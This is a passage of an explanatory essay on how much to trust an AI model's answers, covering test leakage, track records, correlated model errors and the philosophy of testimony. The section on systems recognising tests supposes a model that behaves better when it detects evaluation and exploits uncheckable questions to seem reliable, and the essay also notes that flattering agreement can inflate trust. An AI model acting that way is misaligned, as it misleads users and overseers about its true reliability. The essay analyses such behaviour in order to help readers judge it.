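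An answer can also leak through the prompt. A registered plan may include results from a pilot study, for example, and Vivalt had a model look for such explanations when a forecast was almost exactly right. Answers can also leak through web search when developers test forecasting systems on past events, which they like to do because they can change the system and run it on the same questions again. A search for news from before an election may return a page that somebody updated afterwards. According to *AI forecasting in 2026*, several papers claim, based on such tests, that language models beat superforecasters, and many of those papers admit to problems with leaked information.

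A modest leak of test answers can make a weak source look useful. Suppose a model answers yes-or-no questions with 55% accuracy, but 20% of the answers in a test have leaked and it gets all of those right. It will score 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.55, or 64%. If its errors are evenly divided between "yes" and "no", the likelihood ratio estimated from the test is about 1.8, but the ratio on new questions is only about 1.2.

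A dispute over a biological discovery shows how hard it can be to trace where an answer came from. In September 2026, Anthropic said Claude had helped discover a new enzyme system (Reuters, *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system*). A group in Copenhagen says it had studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude (The New York Times, *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?*).

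The dispute is about credit, but it also affects what we can learn about Claude from the discovery. If the group's findings reached the model through its prompt or its training, and already contained the main idea, Claude's answer was recall. If the findings that reached it contained only some of the pieces, Claude may have made an inference like Swanson's. If they never reached it, the answer was a successful prediction. The enzyme system is real in all three cases, but how much confidence the episode should give a biologist in Claude's next suggestion, where no group like the one in Copenhagen has already done the work, depends on which case is true.

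Researchers could investigate by giving the same task to a version of the model that finished training before the group shared anything, with none of the group's findings in the prompt. If it reached the same conclusion, leakage wouldn't be needed to explain the original result. A failure would be harder to interpret, because the older version might be less capable.

### Open problems in mathematics

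In mathematics, a reader can sometimes accept a proof without trusting its author. Lean is a computer language for writing mathematical statements and proofs precisely enough for a program to check. A small core program, the kernel, accepts a proof only if every step follows from the axioms or earlier results by fixed rules, which are the same whether a professor or a language model wrote the proof.

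When a proof passes a formal check, the reader doesn't need to know how often the model is right, whether it believes the theorem or whether it is honest. In Khaitan and colleagues' test, GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra settled far fewer conjectures than it had expected to, so its belief that it could prove one was weak evidence that it could. But this overconfidence would not weaken a proof that passed a formal check.

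In October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, with a post called *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Many came with formal proofs in Lean. OpenAI warned that the results without formal proofs could contain errors, as The Next Web reported in *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released*. To judge those results, a reader has to rely on the model's track record or wait for mathematicians to check the arguments.

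The most important question a formal check leaves open is whether the formal statement means what the mathematician intended. In Lean, for instance, subtracting 5 from 3 gives 0 if both are natural numbers, because the natural numbers don't include −2. Someone who forgets this can write a statement that looks like a famous conjecture but is much easier to prove. A reader should also check which axioms the proof uses, since anyone can add an axiom that makes a theorem trivial. The kernel, which checks the proof, could also have a bug, though many people have examined it.

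Mistakes in formal statements are more common among the statements a model proves than among all the statements it attempts. Suppose a developer gives a model 100 open conjectures in formal language, and two of them contain mistakes that make them easy to prove. The model proves those two and 8 of the other 98. Then 2% of the statements it attempted are faulty, but 20% of the ones it proved are. All ten proofs are valid, so running the checker again won't find the two mistakes, and a person who knows the subject has to read the statements.

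Formal checking also can't show that a result is new. In October 2025, an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists these problems, replied that "open" on his site meant only that he knew of no solution. GPT-5 had found the solutions in existing papers. This literature search was useful, but it didn't show how well GPT-5 could solve problems that nobody had solved.

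The chemist has no equivalent of Lean. No fixed set of rules derives a molecule's effect on the liver from its structure, so she can check an answer about toxicity only by testing the compound. Until she does, she has to rely on how well the model has answered other questions.

### From a track record to an unchecked question

Suppose that she checks 300 of the model's answers and finds no errors. If its error rate were p, and each answer had the same independent chance of being wrong, the probability of a perfect record would be (1 − p)³⁰⁰. This falls to 5% when p is about 1%:

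0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

She can therefore say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 1%. This follows from the rule of three, which puts the limit at roughly 3 divided by the number of checks when no errors are found. A single error would have raised the limit to about 1.6%.

The calculation assumes that the checks are independent. If her 300 compounds belong to 20 chemical families, and the model is either right or wrong about a whole family, she has in effect made 20 checks, and the limit is about 14%. Vivalt's 862 forecasts came from only 21 papers, so she averaged the errors within each paper before combining them.

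It also assumes that the next question comes from the same pool as the 300. Suppose one question in 200 in that pool concerns a new type of molecule, and the model gets all of these wrong and everything else right. A random sample of 300 would miss the new type about 22% of the time, and the model would then have a perfect record. If the chemist's compound is of the new type, the model will be wrong about it, even though the 1% limit is still correct for the pool as a whole.

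Hard, novel and uncheckable questions differ from those in a track record because an answer enters the record only if somebody can find out whether it was right. This favours questions that resolve soon, have a precise outcome and are easy to investigate. Vivalt's study began with 14,103 possible questions from 39 papers, but she could score only 1,459 of them in her main analysis, mostly because the papers didn't report a result that clearly matched. Nobody knows whether the models she tested would have done as well on the rest.

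Time has a similar effect. Metaculus needs questions that resolve within a few months. Hindustan Times describes a 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues in which superforecasters predicted events 300 days away about as well as ordinary forecasters predicted events 60 days away. People found more distant events harder to predict, so a forecaster's record on events a few months away is likely to overstate their accuracy about the next decade.

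A novel question may also require a method that the model never needed before. A model could do well on 300 known types of compound by comparing each with its closest relatives, but that method would fail on a compound that has none. People are especially likely to ask a model such questions, because they can look up the easier ones. Training may not have prepared the model for them, because developers can correct its mistakes only where somebody can check its answers.

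Even a small change in the form of a question can make an AI system's answers worse. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* describes a test by the Forecasting Research Institute about a year earlier, in which AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions, such as how likely a stock market crash is if the Democrats win the next election. The testers thought the systems didn't fully understand what a condition was. Experts expected gradual improvement but still thought AI systems were worse than superforecasters at conditional questions, even though the systems had matched superforecasters on ordinary ones.

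Policy-makers usually want to know what a decision would cause, which is harder still. For example, a crash might be more likely after a Democratic victory only because voters were already worried about the economy. Vivalt's results are encouraging here, because nearly all the effects in her study were causal effects from randomised experiments. But each forecast came with a detailed description of who would receive what and how researchers would measure the outcome, and few political decisions come with a comparable description.

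### Does success on easy questions carry over to hard ones?

Some research suggests that what a model learns from easy questions helps it answer hard ones. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024) gave open language models easy questions, either as extra training or as examples, then tested them on hard ones. The questions ranged from primary-school science to university-level subjects. Models that had seen only easy examples often did about as well on the hard questions as models that had seen hard examples.

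In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) studied a related problem, in which the people who supply the answers know less than the model. They used a model about as capable as GPT-2 to label examples, then trained GPT-4 on those labels, including the wrong ones. GPT-4 did better than the weaker model on a range of language tasks, and an added training technique brought it close to the level of GPT-3.5. It gained much less on predicting which chatbot answers people would prefer.

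Both results probably depend on the stronger model already having the relevant knowledge from pretraining, so that a few easy or imperfect examples were enough to bring it out. They give the chemist some hope that a model trained on well-understood compounds will also use any knowledge it has of less familiar ones, but they don't show that it has such knowledge. The "hard" questions in both studies also had known answers, because the researchers couldn't have marked them otherwise. University exam questions, for example, are hard for students, but many people have already written about them.

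A model can still be less reliable on hard questions than on easy ones. A model trained on easy questions may do as well on hard ones as any other model and still get half of them wrong. The chemist can learn more by sorting the checked compounds by how much they differ from anything in the literature. If the model is correct on 97% of the most familiar compounds, 90% of the next group and 75% of the least familiar, she should start from 75% rather than the average, and expect lower accuracy on her compound because it is less familiar than any of them.

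### When a system recognises a test

A track record is also weaker evidence if the model can tell when somebody is checking. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) asked models to judge which of 1,000 prompts and transcripts came from tests and which came from real use. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had an AUC of 0.83, compared with 0.92 for people. Those models are now old, and more capable ones may do better.

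The effect on a model's test record can be large. Suppose a model is right 99% of the time when it classifies a question as a test and 85% of the time otherwise. It classifies 80% of test questions and 10% of real questions as tests. Its accuracy on the test will be 0.8 × 0.99 + 0.2 × 0.85, or about 96%. In real use it will be 0.1 × 0.99 + 0.9 × 0.85, or about 86%. A user who relied on the test would expect about one error in 26 answers and get about one in 7.

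A model may have learned in training, without any intent to deceive, to reason at length about anything that looks like an exam question and to give quick, agreeable replies to casual ones. A model that was trying to appear more reliable than it was would also benefit from the fact that many important questions obviously can't be checked. It wouldn't need to detect a hidden test to recognize that nobody will soon find out whether its predictions about the world in fifty years were right.

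Forecasting tests avoid part of this problem. A model that recognises a ForecastBench question still can't look up an answer that doesn't exist yet, so a good score shows that it can forecast well, though not that it will make the same effort for an ordinary user.

The chemist can reduce the difference between test and use by making her checks look like her real questions. A colleague might have unpublished test results for 30 similar compounds. If she mixes these compounds with her untested ones and asks about all of them in the same words, the model has little basis for telling the two groups apart. If it gets all 30 right, she can say with 95% confidence that its error rate is below about 10% for compounds drawn in the same way as her colleague's.

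## How far one report, or several, should change your mind

The chemist can multiply her odds by a likelihood ratio only if she knows how often a system is right and wrong about compounds like hers. She may have no such record for a new model. A surprising answer could then mean that her compound is toxic or that the model is unreliable, and she has to weigh both possibilities at once.

### A source of unknown reliability

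Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann analysed this problem in *Bayesian Epistemology* (2003). In their model, a reliable source always tells the truth, while an unreliable one says "yes" with probability a whether or not the claim is true. The hearer doesn't know which kind of source she has, so she starts with a probability r that it is reliable and a probability h that the claim is true. She assumes that the source's reliability and the claim's truth are independent.

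If the claim is true, the source will say "yes" with probability r + a(1 − r). If the claim is false, only an unreliable source will say "yes", so the probability is a(1 − r). Bayes' theorem then gives:

probability of the claim after a "yes" = h(r + a(1 − r)) / (hr + a(1 − r))

The denominator is the total probability of hearing "yes". The term hr is the share that comes from reliable sources, so after a "yes" the probability that the source is reliable is hr / (hr + a(1 − r)).

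Suppose that h is 10% and that r and a are both 50%. A "yes" then raises the probability of the claim to 0.075 / 0.3, or 25%, and lowers trust in the source from 50% to 0.05 / 0.3, or about 17%. To see why, imagine 1,000 sources, each answering about a different claim of this kind. The 500 reliable ones say "yes" only to their 50 true claims. The 500 guessers say "yes" 250 times and are right 25 times. So 75 of the 300 "yes" answers are correct, and 50 come from reliable sources.

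A reliable source would say "yes" to only 10% of such claims, while a guesser says "yes" to half of them. In general, a "yes" multiplies the odds that the source is reliable by h/a, so it lowers trust when the claim was less probable than a guesser's "yes" and raises trust when the claim was more probable. A "no" in the same example would have raised trust to 64% and lowered the claim's probability to about 4%.

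A surprising report counts against its source only if a guesser would often have made it. Suppose the chemist asks which of 20 liver proteins her compound binds to, and the model names one she had given a 10% chance. A guesser would name that protein only 5% of the time, so h/a is now 2. Her trust in the model rises from 50% to 67%, and the probability that it named the right protein rises from 10% to 70%. She learns much more from this answer than from a "yes", although she started with the same trust and the same 10%.

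She also has to avoid discounting a report twice. The 25% in the first example already allows for the chance that the source is guessing. If she lowered her trust to 17% and redid the calculation with that figure, she would get about 13%, because she would be counting her surprise twice.

### Judging a source by what it says

People disagree about whether they should revise their trust in a source because of what it tells them. Doing so protects them from bad sources even when they can't check the claims. If a model told the chemist that a sip of water destroys the liver, she would be right to doubt its next answer without testing the claim in a laboratory.

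The same method can entrench her mistakes. Suppose a model is always right about toxicity, and she wrongly gives a true claim a probability of 1%. When the model answers "yes", her probability for the claim rises to only 2.9%, and her trust in the model falls from 50% to 2%. She then asks about a second compound, which she thinks is as likely to be toxic as not. A "yes" now raises her probability to only 51%, when it would have raised it to 75% with her original trust. Her mistake about the first claim therefore keeps her from learning almost anything from the model about the second compound. A system that knows much more than its user is especially likely to lose her trust this way, because its answers will contradict her wherever she is confidently wrong.

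The method can also raise her trust in a model that flatters her. If the model simply agrees with three claims she already thinks are 90% likely, each agreement multiplies the odds that it is reliable by 0.9 / 0.5, or 1.8. Her trust in it rises from 50% to 85%, although nobody has checked any of its answers.

These calculations are correct given her starting probabilities. If the claims she rates at 10% really are true 10% of the time, lowering her trust after a surprising "yes" will serve her well on average. So the dispute is largely about how good her own opinions are, and she has most reason to doubt them on the hard questions that lead her to consult a system. The worst case is an extreme opinion, because, as *Modeling Partially Reliable Information Sources* (Haenni and Hartmann, 2005) points out, no number of reports can move someone who starts at 0% or 100%.

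She does better if she bases her trust mainly on answers that somebody has checked. If a track record had raised r to 99%, a "yes" would increase the claim's probability from 10% to 96%, and her trust would fall only to 95%. She could then learn something surprising from the source and still trust it.

### When a second source agrees

In the first example, a "yes" had a likelihood ratio of 0.75 / 0.25, or 3. If a second source with the same r and a also says "yes", and the two are independent, she can multiply by 3 again. The odds go from 1 to 9 up to 1 to 3, and then to even, or 50%. Haenni and Hartmann give a formula for any number of reports, which for n agreeing ones becomes:

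probability of the claim = h / (h + (1 − h) × xⁿ), where x = a(1 − r) / (r + a(1 − r))

Here x is one third. A third agreeing source raises the claim's probability to 75%, and a fourth raises it to 90%. Agreement also restores trust in each source, from 17% after one report to 33% after two and 50% after three, because independent guessers would agree less often.

Two sources are independent, in the sense used here, if one's answer doesn't change the probability of the other's once you know whether the claim is true. Two good sources will still usually agree, because the facts influence both. They are not independent if they tend to agree for some other reason.

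The simplest such reason is copying. If the second source always repeats the first, it adds no evidence, and the probability that the compound is toxic stays at 25%. Suppose instead that it copies with probability 0.6 and otherwise answers independently. After a "yes" from the first source, it will also say "yes" with probability 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.75, or 0.9, if the compound is toxic, and 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.25, or 0.7, if it is harmless. The ratio of these two probabilities is about 1.3, so a second "yes" raises the probability of toxicity only to 30%.

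The possibility of copying doesn't weaken the evidence when the second source disagrees with the first. The second source can say "no" only when it isn't copying the first source's "yes", so its "no" counts as much as an independent source's. It would cancel the "yes" exactly and return the claim's probability to 10%. The chemist can use the disagreement without knowing how often the second source copies.

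The value of asking the same source again is less obvious. In Bovens and Hartmann's model, an unreliable source can make a new random guess each time, so repeated agreement is a sign that it isn't guessing. If r is 20% and a is 10%, two "yes" answers from one source have a ratio of 26, compared with about 12 for one "yes" from each of two independent sources. They used cases where one source gives stronger evidence than two to criticise the variety-of-evidence thesis, which holds that varied evidence supports a claim more strongly than uniform evidence.

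This conclusion depends on the assumption that unreliable sources guess at random. Claveau, in *The Independence Condition in the Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, identifies that assumption as one of two limitations of the model. If an unreliable source has a fixed bias and repeats its mistakes, a second "yes" from it adds nothing, and the ratio stays at 3.5. Language models often have such biases. For example, a language model that calls every molecule with a nitro group toxic will do so however often the chemist asks.

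### The jury theorem and its condition

The Marquis de Condorcet published the best-known argument for counting votes in 1785. If each voter on a yes-or-no question is more likely to be right than wrong, and the voters are independent in the sense just described, the majority's accuracy rises toward certainty as the group grows. For example, if each voter is right 70% of the time, the majority is right 78% of the time in a group of three and 90% of the time in a group of nine.

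Shared errors remove the guarantee. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) gives the variance of the share of right answers among N voters who are each right with probability p:

variance = p(1 − p)/N × (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

The error correlation, ρ, is 0 when one voter's mistakes are unrelated to another's and 1 when they always go wrong together. If ρ is 0, the variance shrinks towards zero as voters join. If it stays above 0, the variance never falls below p(1 − p)ρ. Comparing this with a group of independent voters gives an effective number of votes:

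effective number = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

This can never exceed 1/ρ. At a correlation of 0.3, even a thousand voters are worth no more than 3.3 independent ones.

Correlated errors also limit how accurate a majority vote can be. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) derives this limit for a mathematical model in which a common factor influences every voter's errors. If each voter is right 80% of the time and the correlation between the hidden scores that determine their errors is 0.5, the majority is right only about 88% of the time, even with an unlimited number of voters.

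### How often language models share mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that language models share many errors. It compared 349 models on one set of multiple-choice questions and 71 on another, measuring how often two models gave the same answer when both were wrong. In the larger group, their answers matched 42% of the time on average, compared with 13% if they had chosen randomly among the wrong options. In the smaller group, the average was 60%, compared with 33% by chance. Two models from different companies, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions they both got wrong.

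Kim and colleagues measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. The rate was higher for models from the same company or with the same basic design. It was also higher for more accurate models, even after the researchers allowed for those factors. The rate doesn't measure how often two models get the same question wrong.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, developed a measure called CAPA that covers both. It compares how often two models agree with how often independent models of the same accuracy would agree:

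CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

If two models are each right on 90% of four-option questions, and their answers are independent, they should agree on about 81% of the questions, mostly because both are right. If they agree on 88% instead, their CAPA is about 0.36, on a scale where 0 means no more agreement than independence predicts and 1 means complete agreement. The full measure uses the probabilities that models give to each option, not only their final choices. Across 130 models, Goel and colleagues found that more capable models were more similar by this measure, even when they came from different developers.

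More recent studies estimate how many independent opinions a group of models is worth. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine were worth about 2.2 independent votes. All nine agreed on 319 of the 1,000 items, and 90.9% of those answers were right, whereas unanimous independent voters of the same accuracy would have been right 99.99% of the time. An answer counted as right if it matched the majority opinion of 100 people, so some "errors" may be defensible readings of an ambiguous sentence.

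In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) tested newer models as judges of which of two responses was better. The table shows their results on 400 pairs from a benchmark that gives a preferred response for each pair.

| Judges | Average accuracy | Error correlation | Effective number | Majority accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five small open models | 66% | 0.20 | 2.8 | 70.5% |
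| Three Gemini models | 87% | 0.42 | 1.6 | 88.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93.3% |
| All six Gemini, GPT, Claude and Grok models | 89% | 0.44 | 1.9 | 90.0% |
| Those six and the five open models | 78% | 0.19 | 3.8 | 91.5% |

Three of the strongest models, from three competing companies, were together worth about 1.4 independent judges. If two models are each right 92% of the time and their errors are independent, they are right in 99% of the cases where they agree. With an error correlation of 0.56, that falls to about 95%, only three points better than either model alone.

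Adding the weaker open models to the six stronger ones doubled the effective number and made the majority slightly more accurate. But the three strongest models did even better, because a panel gains little from independent opinions that are often wrong. Hossain and colleagues warn that the effective number measures lost independence and doesn't predict a majority's accuracy.

Errors in the benchmark could explain part of the high correlation among strong models. Suppose 4% of its labels mark the wrong answer as better, and two models are each right 96% of the time and make their mistakes independently. Each would appear right about 92% of the time, and their apparent errors would correlate at about 0.46. Hossain and colleagues found that changing up to 10% of the labels at random barely affected the correlation among their open judges, but those judges made many more mistakes than the strong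 models, so a few bad labels had less effect.

Forecasts pose a similar problem. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all old models, on 568 questions from Metaculus. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, while Spiro cites 0.1 to 0.3 as typical between people. But each error was the difference between a forecast and what happened. Two perfect forecasters who both give a fair coin a 50% chance of heads will always be off by 50 points in the same direction. Some of the 0.77 therefore reflects how uncertain the events were, and the figure overstates how far the models shared avoidable mistakes.

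### Asking several models, or one model many times

Independently developed models can still correct one another. In *LLMs as a Jury*, Liu (2026) had Qwen3-235B write 12 solutions to each problem, then compared ways of choosing among them. On 30 problems from a 2024 mathematics competition, the model's own most common answer was right 36.7% of the time. Choosing the answer that a panel of four different models reached most often raised this to 56.7%, the best result possible from those solutions. On graduate-level science questions, the panel's advantage was only 2.6 points, too small to distinguish from chance.

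The panel did well in mathematics because a problem has many possible wrong answers. If one model makes a slip in algebra and another misreads the question, they will probably reach different wrong numbers, while all the models that solve the problem reach the same right one. Liu found that the whole panel agreed on the same wrong answer for none of the competition problems, 3% of the science questions, and 14.3% of a broad set of multiple-choice questions.

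A yes-or-no question gives no such protection, because two models that are both wrong must give the same answer. The chemist can learn more from agreement if she asks a question with many possible answers, such as which protein the compound binds to or at what dose it harms liver cells. If three models independently name the same protein out of 20, a coincidence is unlikely, though they may all have learned the same mistake from the same paper.

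A larger panel may do worse than its best member. In Kohli's tests, the best single model was right on 84.2% of one set of questions and 91.2% of another, while the panel of nine was right on 77.7% and 88.7%. On a third set they almost tied. But to use the best model instead of a vote, a reader has to know which model is best on her kind of question, and she can learn that only from checked answers. A bad choice can lead to many more wrong answers. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 305 multiple-choice questions without web access, and the best model was right on 90.5% and the worst on 57.7%.

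Asking one model many times mainly removes its random slips. If a model gives the right answer to an easy question in 90% of runs, the majority of nine runs will be right 99.9% of the time. On a hard question where it is right in only 40% of runs, the majority will be right 27% of the time, because voting strengthens whichever answer the model tends to give. In both cases, users see nine runs that mostly agree. Across a whole set of questions, this means that the runs' errors are correlated. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026) gives the example of eight attempts with an error correlation of 0.3, which are worth 2.6 independent ones. The paper also tested whether telling attempts to use different strategies, such as working backwards from the goal, would make their errors less alike. It concluded that this intuitive idea was wrong and that the model's capability mattered most.

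Having one model check another's answers has the same problem. Kim and colleagues found that models used as examiners overrated models less accurate than themselves, because they marked a wrong answer as right whenever they shared the mistake. In a test by Goel and colleagues, one Qwen model judged 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model scored 51% on the multiple-choice versions of the questions and the smaller Qwen model scored 41%.

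The chemist can avoid most of these problems by treating the combined answers of several models as one report and measuring its likelihood ratio directly. Suppose three models each call 80% of toxic compounds and 15% of harmless ones toxic, so that one "toxic" answer has a ratio of 80/15, or about 5.3. If she assumed the models were independent, she would cube that ratio to get about 152, which would raise her probability that a compound is toxic from 10% to 94%. But suppose tests on known compounds show that all three models say "toxic" for 68% of the toxic ones and 9% of the harmless ones. The ratio for three "toxic" answers is then about 7.6, and her probability should rise only to 46%. One model alone would have raised it to 37%, so the other two add some evidence, but far less than they would if they were independent.

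### When the reader has evidence too

So far the chemist has had only a starting probability of her own. If she also has evidence about the compound, she can either defer, which means adopting the system's probability as hers, or combine that probability with what she knows.

She should defer completely if the system has all her evidence and uses it at least as well as she does, provided that its stated probabilities are calibrated for such questions and that it reports them faithfully, because her own opinion then adds no information. If such a system gives a 40% chance of toxicity, her probability should be 40% too. Averaging this with her own estimate of 20% would count some of the evidence twice and give weight to her mistakes.

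Someone who has information the system lacks should combine her own judgment with the system's. In an example from the psychologist Paul Meehl, a formula gives a professor a 90% chance of going to the cinema tonight, but his doctor knows that the professor has just broken his leg. The doctor should overrule the formula, even if it is excellent.

Suppose the chemist has exposed liver cells to her compound and obtained a result that is four times as probable for a toxic compound as for a harmless one. Starting from 10%, this would take her to 31%. The model, which hasn't seen the result, says 40%. If her test and the model's evidence are independent in the sense above, and the model also started from 10%, the rule is:

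combined odds = model's odds × her odds / starting odds

Multiplying the model's odds (0.67) by hers (0.44) and dividing by the starting odds (0.11) gives combined odds of about 2.7, or a probability of 73%. This is higher than either estimate because each rests on separate evidence that raised the probability well above 10%. Averaging the two probabilities would have given about 35%, as if the second piece of evidence counted against the first.

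The 73% would be too high if the two opinions shared evidence. If hers came from papers that were also in the model's training text, she would be counting those papers twice. Her opinion may also come from a model, if she or a colleague consulted one earlier. Spiro looked for this kind of influence among human forecasters, using 179 questions that were open before and after the launch of ChatGPT. The human forecasts did move towards the models' forecasts, but no clear sign of influence remained after he allowed for both sets of forecasts getting closer to the truth. The study had only about a 23% chance of detecting an effect as small as the one it estimated, so it can't rule out an effect that small.

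Past cases can show whether her judgement adds anything. She could take the tested compounds that the model had given about a 40% chance of being toxic, and divide them by whether she had suspected they were toxic before seeing the model's answers. If 40% of each group turned out to be toxic, she should defer to the model. If 60% of the suspected compounds were toxic but only 25% of the others, she knew something that the model's ratings didn't properly account for. This may be true even if she is less accurate than the model overall.

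With no past cases to go by, she can ask the model twice, first without her test result and then with it. She should describe the test and its error rates but leave out her own conclusion, so the model can't just agree with it. If its answer moves from 40% to about 73%, it has given the test about the weight she would have, and she can use the new figure without counting the test again. If it stays at 40%, she should find out whether the answer reflects a good reason to discount the test, such as a known problem with that type of cell, before she combines the 40% with the test result herself.

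## Whether a machine can be an informant or only an instrument

The chemist needs error rates to know how much a model's answer should change her mind, but she rarely measures her colleagues' error rates. If one of them tells her the freezer has broken down, she believes him. Philosophers disagree about what entitles her to believe him and whether the same thing could entitle her to believe a machine.

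### The good informant

In *Knowledge and the State of Nature* (1990), Edward Craig asks what people need the concept of knowledge for. He imagines a small community whose members depend on one another for information. A villager who wants to know whether a tiger is coming, but can't see for herself, has to find someone who can tell her. *The genealogical method in epistemology* (Kusch and McKenna, 2018) lists what she looks for in an informant on Craig's account. He should be honest, understandable, within reach, able to convince her, as likely to be right as her needs require, and recognisable as a good informant on this question. She recognises him by some visible property that correlates with being right, such as sitting at the top of a tree.

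Craig thinks our concept of knowledge developed from the need to flag good informants. In his story, villagers also recommend informants to others, often without knowing how much depends on the answer, so they come to demand that an informant be very likely to be right. They also stop requiring that the informant be within reach, or that every inquirer be able to recognise him. Someone who meets this standard is a knower. Craig intends the story to explain what the concept does for us, and doesn't claim that it happened.

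The chemist's model easily meets three of the six conditions, since it is within reach, understandable and convincing. Whether it is accurate and honest enough depends on the question and on its training. The last condition is the hardest to meet. Fluency makes a model convincing, but unlike a seat at the top of a tree, it is not a sign of being right, because a model can write just as fluently when it is wrong.

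Craig also distinguishes an informant from a mere source of information. A tree is a source of information about its age, because we can count its rings. A person can be one too, as when a colleague walks in with a wet coat and we learn that it is raining without his telling us. MacBain (2004) explains in *Epistemic Analysis and the Possibility of Good Informants* that an informant, by contrast, co-operates with the inquirer and can understand why she wants to know. If the chemist asks a colleague whether a compound dissolves in water, he may realise that she plans to inject it into mice, and warn her that it breaks down in light.

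Craig describes an informant as a co-operating member of our species, which excludes language models by definition. But a model that knew about the mice might well give the same warning. This makes it more useful than a tree, but less safe in one respect. A source that adjusts its answers to what the chemist is trying to do may also adjust them to what she hopes is true, while her hopes can't change the number of rings in a tree.

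MacBain defends Craig against several critics, including Jonathan Dancy, who objects that when we are ill we want a doctor we can recognise, but being recognisable isn't part of being a doctor. MacBain replies that recommendations link the two, because people who call someone a knower are certifying him for anybody's use. MacBain's own criticism is that Craig set out to replace a vague concept with a better one, but the replacement may be neither exact nor simple enough. Craig doesn't say what evidence an informant needs, or how to specify the property by which we recognise him. The chemist has the same difficulty in practice, because she knows to look for a property that correlates with being right, but Craig's account doesn't tell her which one.

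### Whether a hearer needs reasons to trust

David Hume argued in 1748 that we may rely on what people tell us only because we have found that their reports usually match the facts. This view is called reductionism because it reduces the justification for believing testimony to perception, memory and inference. Thomas Reid replied in 1764 that children trust others before they have any such experience, and are right to do so. Non-reductionists, who follow Reid, hold that a hearer may believe what she is told unless she has a reason not to.

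A common objection to reductionism is that nobody has checked enough reports to justify trusting testimony. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives Alvin Plantinga's example of a five-year-old whose father tells him that Australia is a large country with a continent to itself. The boy seems entitled to believe this, though he has hardly tested his father's record on geography. James Van Cleve answers that over a lifetime he has confirmed thousands of reports, such as that there is beer in the fridge. He thinks how many of his checks succeeded matters, not what share of his beliefs he has checked. Jennifer Lackey doubts that such checks can support trust in testimony generally, because reports differ so much in kind. For example, confirming a report about beer in the fridge gives little reason to believe one about Greece 2,500 years ago.

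Lackey nevertheless thinks hearers need positive reasons to believe what they are told. She imagines that an alien drops what looks like a diary in English, describing events on its home planet. A finder who believed it would be gullible, since she has no reason to think that the marks are English or that the writer was sincere. Christopher Green replies that if we suddenly found ourselves in a strange place, we would believe what we saw through a window without first proving that it wasn't a screen. Somebody using a language model for the first time is in a similar position to the diary's finder, because the sentences look familiar but she knows little about the process that produced them.

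A third position, the assurance view, starts from what a speaker does when she tells somebody something. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* (2006) uses an example from Kant. If I pack a suitcase in front of you, I give you evidence that I am leaving town. If I tell you that I am leaving, I invite you to believe me, and I take responsibility for the truth of what I say. Richard Moran, Angus Ross and Edward Hinchman argue that because the speaker takes this responsibility, the hearer has less of her own. Sanford Goldberg points out that the hearer may still have a good deal of responsibility, just as a client who leaves the law to her lawyer still has to choose the lawyer carefully.

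### Where an AI system's answers belong

The simplest proposal is to treat a model's answers as instrument readings. Ernest Sosa holds that we may rely on an instrument if it is reliable and we have grounds for assuming so, either from using it or from what others tell us. Iizuka (2024), in *Taking It Not at Face Value*, improves on this by requiring stability instead of accuracy. The owner of a clock that is always ten minutes fast can work out the time from it, but she couldn't if it were sometimes five minutes slow and sometimes four hours fast. The chemist could use a model in the same way, correcting for its known errors, without deciding whether it has beliefs or intentions.

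Freiman (2023), in *Analysis of Beliefs Acquired from a Conversational AI*, objects that theories of instruments examine the device and the user's eyesight but neglect the content of the belief the user forms. A fuel gauge has one scale, while a language model can produce a sentence about almost anything. This is a good reason not to treat a model as one instrument with one error rate. Its answers could still be readings, but a user has to interpret them and needs a separate record of the model's accuracy for each kind of question.

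Iizuka argues that whether a model counts as a testifier or an instrument depends on how the user takes its answer. A user who believes something is toxic because the model answered "toxic" is treating it as a testifier, while one who corrects the answer for a known quirk is treating it as an instrument. ChatGPT, for example, tended to translate the philosophical term "reliabilism" into the wrong Japanese words, and a user who knew the pattern could substitute the correct term. We can treat people as instruments too. In a well-known story, the investor Joseph Kennedy heard a shoeshine boy recommend buying shares, concluded that the market was about to fall, and sold his own.

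Others hold that a machine can give real testimony. Green describes a phone call in which a computer-generated voice warns a customer about suspicious activity on her credit card. She might be unable to tell it from a call by a human employee. Green argues that two beliefs are of the same type if they have the same content, come from the same abilities in the hearer, feel the same to her and are equally well justified, and that putting such beliefs in separate categories would be needless duplication.

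Many philosophers reply that testimony is an act, and that a machine doesn't perform it. Elizabeth Fricker calls automated train announcements fake testimony. Freiman finds that most theories require a testifier to have intentions, to be answerable for what it asserts, and to be something people can trust rather than merely rely on. Green's argument also doesn't establish how much to trust a model, because it applies only if the chemist would be as justified in believing the model as in believing a toxicologist, which is the point in dispute.

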